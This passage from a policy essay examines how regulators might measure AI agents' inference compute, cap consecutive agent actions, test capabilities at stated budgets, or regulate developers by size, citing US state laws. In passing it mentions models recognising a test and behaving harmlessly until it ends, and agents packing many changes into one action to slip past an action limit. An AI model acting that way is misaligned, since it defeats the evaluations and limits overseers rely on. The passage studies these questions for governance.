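4. If an AI model produced any of these inputs, repeat the process for that model's output.
5. Stop wherever a human made a significant change to the input.

An earlier computation that had some physical path to the output counts as part of the run unless the accountant has a clear reason to believe that it made no difference.

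This gives a clear answer for parts of the example. All ten sub-agents count, even one whose report the main agent ignored, because a different report could have led to different changes. Dividing a job among many agents therefore doesn't reduce the total. The model's training also counts, which adds 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs if the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens.

But including training compute makes the total almost useless for comparing agents. All the inference in the example, including last week's plan, is about one part in 700,000 of the training compute, so the database job and a request for a recipe would have the same total to five digits. A regulator interested in agents would have to look at inference compute separately.

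That part can grow without obvious limit. Suppose the company has 1,000 stored plans and the agent's search picked the most relevant. If one of the other 999 had been different, the search might have picked that one instead, so all 1,000 belong in the graph. If each plan took 100 attempts, they add 8 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 9,000 times as many as the eleven sessions that did the work. The agents that wrote those plans had also read documents written by other agents. If each document draws on two earlier ones that no person has significantly changed, there are up to a million documents 20 steps back, though in practice many would be the same.

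Training compute can grow in the same way, because the graph includes the training of every model whose text the agent reads. If another company's model, trained with 10^26 FLOPs, wrote last week's plan, reading that one file multiplies the total by 17. The same applies to training data. A small model fine-tuned on eleven unedited web pages, each written by a different model trained with 10^26 FLOPs, would exceed Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOPs on training compute, even if it was fine-tuned on a laptop.

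Whether the manager's "yes" counts as a significant change is a matter of judgment. It adds only one word to a text of about 100,000 tokens, but the agent would have changed nothing in the billing software without it, so the manager arguably made the most important decision in the process. If the approval stops the trace, only the last 20 rounds count, at 5.3 × 10^16 FLOPs. If it doesn't, the inference comes to 8.9 × 10^18 FLOPs, about 170 times as much. The approval probably doesn't stop the trace, since the rule requires a change to the input and the manager left the proposal as it was. A manager who rewrote a third of the proposal would be a harder case, because the rule counts either all the earlier computation or none of it.

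A smaller provision raises a similar problem. When a developer trains several models and people decide which to discard, Aguirre would not count the discarded ones. If the same rule covered plans, last week's work would count as 8 × 10^18 FLOPs when an automatic test chose among the 100 attempts but 8 × 10^16 when an engineer chose, even though the chips performed the same operations.

Aguirre doesn't expect anyone to draw the full graph for every output. *Keep the Future Human* calls that graph the "ground truth" but accepts credible estimates in practice. Estimates work well enough for a model trained on human writing, because its graph is short. For inference, using the speed of the whole cluster avoids the questions about the plan and the approval, because that measure leaves both out.

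### Copies without contact and results without a history

The causal rule undercounts compute when agents work in parallel without any contact. Suppose 50 companies each ask an agent to find the same flaw in a widely used program, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of finding it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent, and the 50 sessions together use 4 × 10^18 FLOPs. But the rule counts only the successful agent's own 8 × 10^16 FLOPs, because the failed searches could not have changed its output. Measuring all the compute that went into the discovery requires counting all 50 sessions, and none of the companies knows about the others.

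Osogami raises this case for agents that search at random, and discusses how to track several agents at once. The proposal concerns their actions, but the same reasoning applies to their compute. A central controller can keep the record if it coordinates the agents, as the main agent does in the database example. Agents that cooperate without a controller would have to tell each other what they have done. Osogami has no solution for agents that help each other by chance.

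Stored results are hard to count because, as Osogami points out, an agent may retrieve an intermediate result without detecting that it came from an earlier run. A plan saved last week as a text file might be three pages long whether it took one attempt or 100, and the main agent can't tell which unless someone attached a record to it.

Even with perfect records, the regulator would have to decide how to assign the plan's compute among the agents that use it. If 1,000 agents use the plan and each includes its full 8 × 10^18 FLOPs, their totals add up to 8 × 10^21, although the chips did the work only once. If only the first agent includes it, the other 999 totals omit compute that those agents relied on. Dividing it equally would mean revising every earlier total whenever another agent opened the file. Causal totals can therefore describe single outputs, but a regulator can't add them up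 to find how much compute a company or country has used.

### Where rules for training stop counting

Developers often use finished models to write training data for new ones, so rules on training compute have also had to settle which compute to count. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. Inference that generates private training data counts, even for samples the developer discards, but inference that generates publicly available data doesn't, because it may be impossible to tell that data from other public text. The guidelines also exclude compute used for training a teacher model for distillation, running safety tests, and failed experiments whose results the developer discards.

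Whether the 8 × 10^18 FLOPs behind last week's plan count as training compute depends on what happens to the text afterwards. If a developer fine-tunes a private model on the 100 attempts, the FLOPs used to generate them count toward that model's training compute, unless the developer published the attempts first. If the company only saves the plan for its agents to read, as in the example, it hasn't trained a model, so the threshold doesn't apply, although the agents may benefit about as much.

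Casper and colleagues propose stricter accounting, built on seven principles:

- Count all the compute and money that a developer spends on the way to the final system.
- Leave out what others spent on resources that are openly available for free.
- Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
- Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
- Require an itemized report that auditors can check.
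- Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
- Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle is mainly meant to stop developers from leaving out teacher models. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, which helped teach it. They credited a draft of the European Commission's guidelines with counting teacher models, but the final version leaves out the compute used to train them.

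| Computation | Aguirre | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of a private teacher model | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Generating public training data | Counts, unless a person significantly changed the data | Doesn't count, with a possible exception for a developer's own recent releases | Doesn't count |
| Generating private training data | Counts, with the same exception for human changes | Counts | Counts |
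| Discarded attempts | Don't count if people chose which to discard | Count | Discarded data counts, but failed experiments don't |

These differences can decide whether a model is above a threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model distilled it from a private teacher trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Ignoring the compute used to generate the data, the model's own training compute is 6.3 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. Adding the teacher's training compute brings the total to 4.4 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold.

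Some of the principles Casper and colleagues propose would transfer well to agents. Their exemption for open resources sets a much clearer stopping point for the trace than Aguirre's "significant change". An auditor can check whether the plan was freely available on a certain date, but the importance of a manager's edits is a matter of opinion. Their reason for the exemption also applies to agents, since records of where open resources came from are often inconsistent. But the exemption would leave a great deal of the computation behind public text uncounted.

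The exemption for reducing risk may matter even more for agents than for training. If a second copy of the model reads everything the eleven agents do and stops them when they break a rule, it could double the job's inference compute. Under a cap that counted this monitor, a company could get more work out of its agents by turning the monitor off. Methods for estimating compute would transfer less well to agents. Casper and colleagues suggest using market prices to estimate the compute behind a closed model's answers, but a model's price is a poor guide to the FLOPs it uses.

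Erben and colleagues have a simpler test for training. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. An equivalent test for agents could count only computation that responds to the current job. That would include the sub-agents' work but not last week's plan, which already existed and which other agents can reuse. The database job would then total 8.8 × 10^17 FLOPs, and nobody would have to search through old files or debate the manager's "yes". However, the excluded plan makes up 90 percent of the inference that the causal rule would include.

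They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20 percent of the total. Applying the limit to the combined share would be important for agents, because each of the eleven sessions in the example is only about 9 percent of the total. If the limit applied to each session separately, all eleven would be exempt.

### Who has the records

Each way of counting needs different records, and they are in different places.

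| What to count | Records needed | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| A model call | Tokens read, written and taken from the cache, plus the model's design | The company that hosts the model, with the developer's help |
| A session | Which calls and sub-agents belong together | The company that runs the agent |
| A user | All the user's accounts and machines | The user; each provider has only its own part |
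| A deployment | Total operations on the chips that serve the model | The owners of the chips |
| Aguirre's causal graph | The origin of everything the agent read, every human change, and the training compute of every model involved | No single party |

Model calls are well recorded. In September 2026, Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Six of the mechanisms monitor what a system does, seven verify the monitoring, and seven enforce limits.

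Ansari rates fifteen of the twenty as currently deployable, including a record of the tokens in each request. Anthropic, for example, reports separate figures for tokens that its models write to the cache, read from the cache and use for reasoning. A regulator who had those figures and knew the model's design could calculate the FLOPs for a call fairly well. All four companies can also link requests to an account, so they have most of what they need to calculate a total for a user who has only one provider.

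"Deployable" here means only that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product, not that the technology would satisfy a regulator. Ansari assigned the ratings alone. A second person checked seven, agreed with five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously. The ratings for basic token counts are the least doubtful because companies already bill customers by these counts.

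Ansari considered a mechanism for verifying chains of delegation from one agent to another, which would help connect the main agent with its ten sub-agents. Ansari left it off the review's final list because at most one academic source described it and none of the four providers offered it. Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign their models' intermediate reasoning, so each can check that a piece of reasoning came from its own model, but outsiders can't yet use these signatures to verify where an agent's work came from.

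The most useful mechanism for Aguirre's rule would be a certificate attached to every output, identifying the input, the model and the secure hardware that produced it. If last week's plan had such a certificate, an accountant could at least begin to trace it. Ansari says these certificates still need research and are roughly five to ten years away. Ansari puts cryptographic proofs that a certain model produced a certain output in the same category, since making them for the largest models takes far too much computation. Running models in secure hardware that can attest to what it is doing is two to three years away. The only mechanism Ansari calls speculative is tracking individual requests' energy and cost for regulatory purposes.

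The logs needed to count a run may also be deleted before anyone checks them. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps them for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Those logs might still cover a plan made last week, but not one made last year. Billing records can last longer, but they show how much a customer used without identifying the file that usage produced.

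Companies that use several providers also have no common format for their records. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, contrasts this with financial accounting, where similar rules let a company combine its accounts at several banks in one set of books. It found no such standard for compute, and asks standards bodies to develop one with the large companies that already track their own use. Casper and colleagues knew of only two public sets of compute accounting guidelines in 2025, one from an industry group and the other the European Commission's draft.

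Regulators can get records more easily from developers than from cloud companies. Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has already sent model providers formal requests for information. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Erben and colleagues say it is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes regulators to obtain data from cloud companies, which may resist to protect their clients' confidentiality. This is a bigger problem for agents than for training, because a developer doesn't necessarily host its own model and may have no record of what other companies' customers do with it.

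Meters in the chips would avoid relying on anyone's software. Under Aguirre's plan, whoever looks after a set of chips would report the total computation those chips perform to a national agency, and later versions of the hardware would report directly to an international one. Keep the Future Human also describes cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to train a model. But a chip's count of operations doesn't show which ones belong to the database job, especially when the chip serves many requests in one batch.

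When someone runs an openly available model on a private machine, there may be no outside record. Ansari finds no shared way to monitor this use and leaves it out of the readiness ratings. A company might run the ten sub-agents on its own server to save money and use a commercial model only for the main agent. The commercial provider's log would look complete but would show only 8 × 10^16 FLOPs, one eleventh of the total.

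These records depend on cooperation, and Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against an uncooperative operator with a state's resources.

### What a complete record would reveal

Rules that match compute to results more exactly reveal more about the people involved. A token count is not very intrusive. It shows that a customer sent 4,500 new tokens at 3:15 and received 500, but not what they were about. Totaling a session also requires knowing which requests belong to the same job, and totaling a user's work requires knowing who the user is. The causal rule is much more intrusive, because an accountant would have to see which files the agent read, who wrote them, and what the manager added or removed.

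Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether existing privacy laws would permit monitoring detailed enough to enforce a rule, and the answer varies between countries. A single request can also involve several countries if the user, the model provider and the data center are in different places. People who support oversight of a few enormous training runs may not support monitoring of their own questions about health or money.

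OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from its monitoring logs, and has a separate option under which it retains no data. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want these arrangements. A rule that required tracing would have to forbid them or accept gaps for some of the most sensitive work. Secure hardware could in principle confirm how much computing took place without revealing the text, but Ansari notes that no legal framework exists for requiring this kind of verification. The hardware also couldn't determine whether a manager's edit was significant, because someone would have to read the edit.

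### Counting the whole cluster

Alternatively, a regulator can count everything a cluster could do, which avoids having to decide what belongs to a run. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, and by the length of the period if it wants total compute. Sub-agents, stored plans and approvals don't affect the result, and nobody has to read a customer's files. Erben and colleagues suggest a database of large clusters and their owners for checking training runs, and the same database would work for inference.

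The result is a reliable upper limit. A company with eight H100s can't perform more than about 2.1 × 10^22 FLOPs in a month, whatever its agents do and however it divides their work. That is about 1/480 of the European training threshold, so a regulator could exempt the company without inspecting its logs. The causal rule can't give that assurance, because another file might always turn out to depend on a long history of earlier computation.

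The figure is much weaker as an estimate of what agents actually did. At 10 percent of peak speed, the service in the example would need about 31,000 H100s for its 100 million sessions a month. A capacity count would give a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOPs, ten times as many as the service performed. The eleven sessions of the database job would take up about three hundredths of a second of that capacity. No regulator could find those sessions in the total, or tell whether the rest of the month's computation went to requests for recipes or to one very large search.

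A capacity count also misses computation done elsewhere whose results the agent uses. The company's eight chips would need about four years at peak speed to perform 10^24 FLOPs, but an agent running on them can read the result of a computation that large in seconds.

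## Other ways to decide which agents to regulate

A regulator who can't reliably count an agent's compute could instead count the agent's actions, test what its model can do, or regulate the company that developed it. The table judges each of these options, along with training compute as a first filter, by four criteria that inference compute mostly fails to meet.

| Basis for the rule | Can someone measure it? | Does it track ability or risk? | Does it last as models improve? | Is the unit clear? |
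|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive actions without a human | Yes, if the company cooperates | Loosely | Probably not without tightening | No |
| Test results at a stated inference budget | Yes, at some expense | Better than the others | Only with repeated tests | Yes, if the rule fixes the test conditions |
| A company's spending or revenue | Yes, from its accounts | Only through the company's size | Longer than a compute threshold | Mostly |
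| Training compute as a filter | Yes, to within a small factor | Loosely | Only with updates | Mostly |

### Limiting how long an agent acts alone

Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. The proposal addresses the most extreme risks, up to human extinction. It relies on designers not to give an agent any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action, such as searching the web or writing a document, should be harmless in normal circumstances. A few in a row are probably harmless too, but nobody can be sure about thousands or millions that a capable planner has combined to reach a goal.

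Many other safety methods define dangerous situations and keep the agent out of them. Osogami considers this impractical in the open world, where nobody can observe everything relevant or list every possible cause of a catastrophe. But an agent can observe its own actions.

The limit rises one action at a time. Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if its risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, agents may take T actions in a row. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

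The reasoning assumes that danger can't jump suddenly. Suppose an unknown function g scores the danger of a sequence, and a score of 0 or less is acceptable. If one more action can raise the score by at most 1, and every sequence of 1,000 actions scores −1 or less, then

g(1,001 actions) ≤ −1 + 1 = 0,

so every sequence of 1,001 actions is acceptable. Osogami points out that training thresholds rely on similar reasoning. If models trained with 10^24 FLOPs have proved very safe, one trained with 10^25 should be acceptable.

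Developers or the companies deploying their agents would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit on the number of actions in a sequence, an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence that sequences shorter than the limit are safe. Limits would differ by type of agent, so an agent that controls machinery might get a lower limit than one that makes pictures. The agent would count its own actions and shut down at the limit.

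With one action per round and a limit of 100, the main agent in the previous section's database job would stay under the limit, because it takes 20 actions, waits for the manager's approval and takes another 20, never more than 20 without approval. An agent with a 250-action job would have to stop for a person after 100 actions and again after 200. The number of actions is the same on any chip, with any tokenizer and at any batch size, which is an advantage over FLOPs.

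Raising the limit to 101 would require evidence about sequences of 100 actions. If 10,000 sessions of that length ended without serious harm, the company could be 95 percent confident that the chance of serious harm was below about 1 in 3,300 per session. That is useful evidence about ordinary accidents but very weak evidence about extinction. Testing every sequence is impossible, since even an agent with 20 possible actions can produce about 10 trillion sequences of ten.

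The limit would also grow slowly. If each monthly review raised it by one action, going from 100 to 1,000 would take 75 years. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy, but leaves the size of the steps to governments and scientists. Doubling the limit each time would pass 1,000 in four reviews, but evidence from 100 actions is a much weaker guide to 200 actions than to 101.

### What counts as an action

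Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software and contact with people, and not individual tokens or internal reasoning. Several agents working together would form an "action graph", and a graph of N actions would be acceptable once all graphs of N − 1 actions had proved very safe. The count for the database job depends heavily on these choices. The first row assumes that ten of the main agent's actions change something outside it.

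| What the regulator counts | Actions |
|---|---|
| Only the main agent's changes to the billing software | 10 |
| The main agent's actions before the approval | 20 |
| All eleven agents' actions before the approval | 420 |
| The same, with the 100 attempts behind last week's plan | 4,420 |
| Every token the main agent writes | 20,000 |

A limit of 100 would allow the job under the first two definitions and stop it under the others. Osogami concedes that which actions to count and how to handle complex groups of agents are open questions.

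Agents can also do more with each action. An agent that can run code could write a program that makes 1,000 changes to a database and start it with one command. Osogami's answer is that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. A strict reading would rule out most of today's coding agents, because they can run arbitrary code.

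Human approval is another weak point. If an agent can take only 100 actions between approvals, a job of 10,000 actions needs about 100 reviews, which would take more than eight hours at five minutes each. A busy manager might type "yes" every time, which would restart the count without the careful supervision Osogami wants.

Osogami acknowledges that the number of actions in a sequence does not measure risk directly, but argues that longer sequences let an agent achieve more, both good and bad. This is plausible for a single agent with a fixed set of actions, but works less well for comparing different jobs. An agent that checks 10,000 invoices takes many more actions than one that emails a company's passwords to a stranger. The limit would also not cover the case that worries Ord most, in which someone uses 100,000 times the normal inference compute to answer one dangerous question, because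 the agent would take only one action, writing a document.

A fixed limit on the number of actions would probably restrict models less as they improved, because a better planner achieves more with each action. Newer models similarly completed longer hacking tasks with a fixed number of tokens. An older model's safe sequences of actions are therefore weak evidence about what a newer model would do with the same number of actions.

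Software for enforcing such limits already exists. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell tools that check an agent's actions against a set of permissions, and that two of these tools can suspend a running agent. Ansari also assessed the permission checks against twelve combinations of attacker type and capability. The checks were adequate in two, partly adequate in four and inadequate in three, and the other three combinations did not apply. Osogami likewise concedes that malicious operators could get around an action limit and would have to be punished under the law afterwards. How to make an agent stop reliably at its limit is also an open question.

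### Testing at a stated inference budget

A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Testers might find that an agent breaks into a simulated network in 3 of 10 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, and the law could impose duties based on that result. The inference budget would then be a condition of the test, and users could still run their agents for as long as they liked.

Part of this is already in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which says that risk assessments should consider the software around the model and the computing resources available at inference, as far as providers can reasonably foresee them. An appendix covers elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model during a test. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*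 (2025), testers must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match what potential misusers could do, for example by adapting inference compute. The institute found flexible token limits in published hacking tests, and results that allowed five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The Code leaves the number of tokens to the provider, and that number can decide the result. Take the AI Security Institute's example of a model that succeeds more often with more tokens, and suppose the law imposed duties on any model that succeeded at least 20 percent of the time. If success rises evenly with the logarithm of the budget, the model reaches that level at about 14 million tokens:

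| Budget per run | Success rate | Duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5% | No |
| 10 million tokens | 17.5% | No |
| 15 million tokens | 20.6% | Yes |
| 50 million tokens | 30% | Yes |

A developer who wanted to avoid the duties could test at 10 million tokens and report the result honestly. So a rule would have to fix the token budget, or at least require results at several budgets. It would also have to fix the number of attempts, the tools, and whether the agent is told if its answers are right, since all of these can change the score.

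Matching what potential misusers would spend is a sensible standard for testing, but it can be expensive. Running the institute's 78 hacking tasks ten times each at about $10 a run would cost $7,800, which any large developer can afford. But an attacker might spend $100,000 on a single target, and testing at that level would cost $7.8 million for one run of each task. Ord adds that someone who steals a model's parameters may need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information for a biological weapon, and could afford a lot of inference for each. Testers would have to estimate performance at the largest budgets from results at smaller ones, and the estimate could be wrong if performance plateaued or a better search program changed how much it improves with spending.

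Despite its difficulties, testing tracks ability much more closely than FLOPs do. Models that use very different amounts of compute can take the same test, and a more efficient model gets no advantage from using less. Testers have to repeat the tests when the model or its scaffolding improves, because the old results become outdated. Some models may also recognize a test and behave harmlessly until it is over, a risk that Osogami raises for advanced agents.

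Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them. Researchers also disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulation is to help settle this. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cautiously consider such a trigger for clearly dangerous models.

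Compulsory tests would weaken the incentive to avoid testing, but the regulator would still need to decide who must run them. The European Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when a model's training compute exceeds a threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOPs falls below that threshold, so its provider would normally have no duty to test it at any inference budget.

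### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone.

One of their reasons is inference scaling. OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini in September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. o1-mini beat many leading models at coding, although it was almost certainly below the threshold. They also ask whether a hundred small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A rule that applies to the company covers both cases without anyone having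 to add up the agents' compute.

A rule that applies to companies can also cover dangers that don't come from a particular model, such as a developer failing to protect a secret training method from spies or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the business. By contrast, a drug manufacturer's later actions rarely make a drug it has already shipped more dangerous.

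A company is also a clearer unit to regulate than a model. Developers constantly adjust models and combine them with other software, so a rule for each new model has to define when a model is new. Under a rule for companies, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it had found in anything it was training or running. It would also report major decisions between those reports, whether or not it called the result a new model.

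Spending is easier to check than FLOPs, but someone would still have to decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as spending on advanced AI research. Casper and colleagues wrote their accounting principles for cost as well as compute because both contain ambiguities. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to evade the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat closely connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

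The larger problem is that a company's size is a poor guide to any particular agent. Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOPs costs $7 million, so $1 billion would pay for about 140 of them. A company could therefore develop a fairly powerful model while spending far less than the limit. An outsider running an open model would not be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers, though they think the leading companies would still need special rules.

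### Which thresholds are law

None of the three US state laws on leading AI developers uses research spending. They combine training compute with revenue.

| Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

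The effective dates come from KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. All three laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and impose additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California counts the revenue of affiliates. A developer therefore can't avoid these duties by moving its sales into a subsidiary.

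New York came closest to a spending threshold. Its legislature originally passed a bill that tested whether a company spent more than $100 million a year on compute, but the amended law uses California's revenue test instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The old test would have counted spending on running agents if the law's definition of compute spending included inference. Under the revenue test, a company with 10^26-FLOP models and $400 million in revenue avoids most of the duties, however many agents it runs.

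The laws mainly require transparency, written safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Illinois will also require independent safety audits. It is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, which gives the state a regular chance to correct an outdated threshold.

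Federal law could replace these rules. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, June 2026). A Senate draft would also override them, but would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

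### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of training thresholds can accept most criticisms of FLOPs and still want to keep the thresholds as a filter, because the FLOP count is available before there is a model to test. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends including a procedure for updating the filter. Ord notes that thresholds became important partly because there was no viable alternative.

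A filter can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a thorough safety test costs $100,000. Testing them all would cost $100 million. If a compute threshold selected 50 models, including 18 of the dangerous ones, testing would cost $5 million. The other 32 would be tested unnecessarily, but that is a minor harm. Missing two dangerous models is the serious problem, and inference scaling makes such misses more likely.

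A regulator could catch some of them by also testing any model that came close to the leaders on public benchmarks, whatever its training compute. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, similarly proposes comparing new models with the best performers of the time, so that the standard rises automatically. This works best if the benchmarks allow plenty of inference compute.

Inference compute could still have a limited role. A large, unexplained increase in a customer's use could prompt questions, as in Caputo's proposal for cloud reporting. A company's total capacity could show whether it can run agents on a very large scale. At $2 per chip-hour, a company spending $1 billion a year on computing could rent about 57,000 H100s continuously, with a combined peak speed of about 5.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Even an estimate off by a factor of two would distinguish this company from one with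 eight chips. Neither measure would detect an individual dangerous agent, since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated network using about $50 of compute.

Ball's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that compute thresholds should no longer trigger regulation. Compute costs money, so companies already try to use less of it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Companies generally want to grow, so company size is a better basis for rules. This reasoning supports revenue thresholds more than the research-spending test that Ball later proposed with Ramakrishnan, because research spending is also a cost that companies try to reduce.

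According to the essay, regulators also face a dilemma. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. The European threshold shows the second problem. In a document published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it and warned that the threshold might soon become unsuitable.

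Even so, the disagreement is narrower than it appears. Ball would still allow reporting requirements at the highest levels of compute. In the later paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan call a compute trigger combined with company-wide rules a possible intermediate step. The state laws come fairly close to this combination.

Van der Geest makes a more basic objection, that even tiny systems can do great harm. The Dutch tax agency used a fairly simple algorithm to look for benefits fraud, and it wrongly flagged many minority and low-income families, some of whom were separated or driven into debt. Van der Geest would keep FLOPs as one input among many, alongside capability tests, studies of real effects and rules for sensitive sectors. The Dutch case strongly supports regulating such uses separately, but it is a weak argument against a filter meant to find the most capable general-purpose models.

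Rules based on how AI is used can also cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected decisions such as hiring. They argue that a business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post.

None of these options deals well with a capable agent that someone runs privately on an open model from a small developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for dangerous systems that are less advanced than the leading ones, and warn that strict controls on owning or using models would threaten personal liberty. They recommend large investments in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help regardless of how much compute an attacker's agent used.
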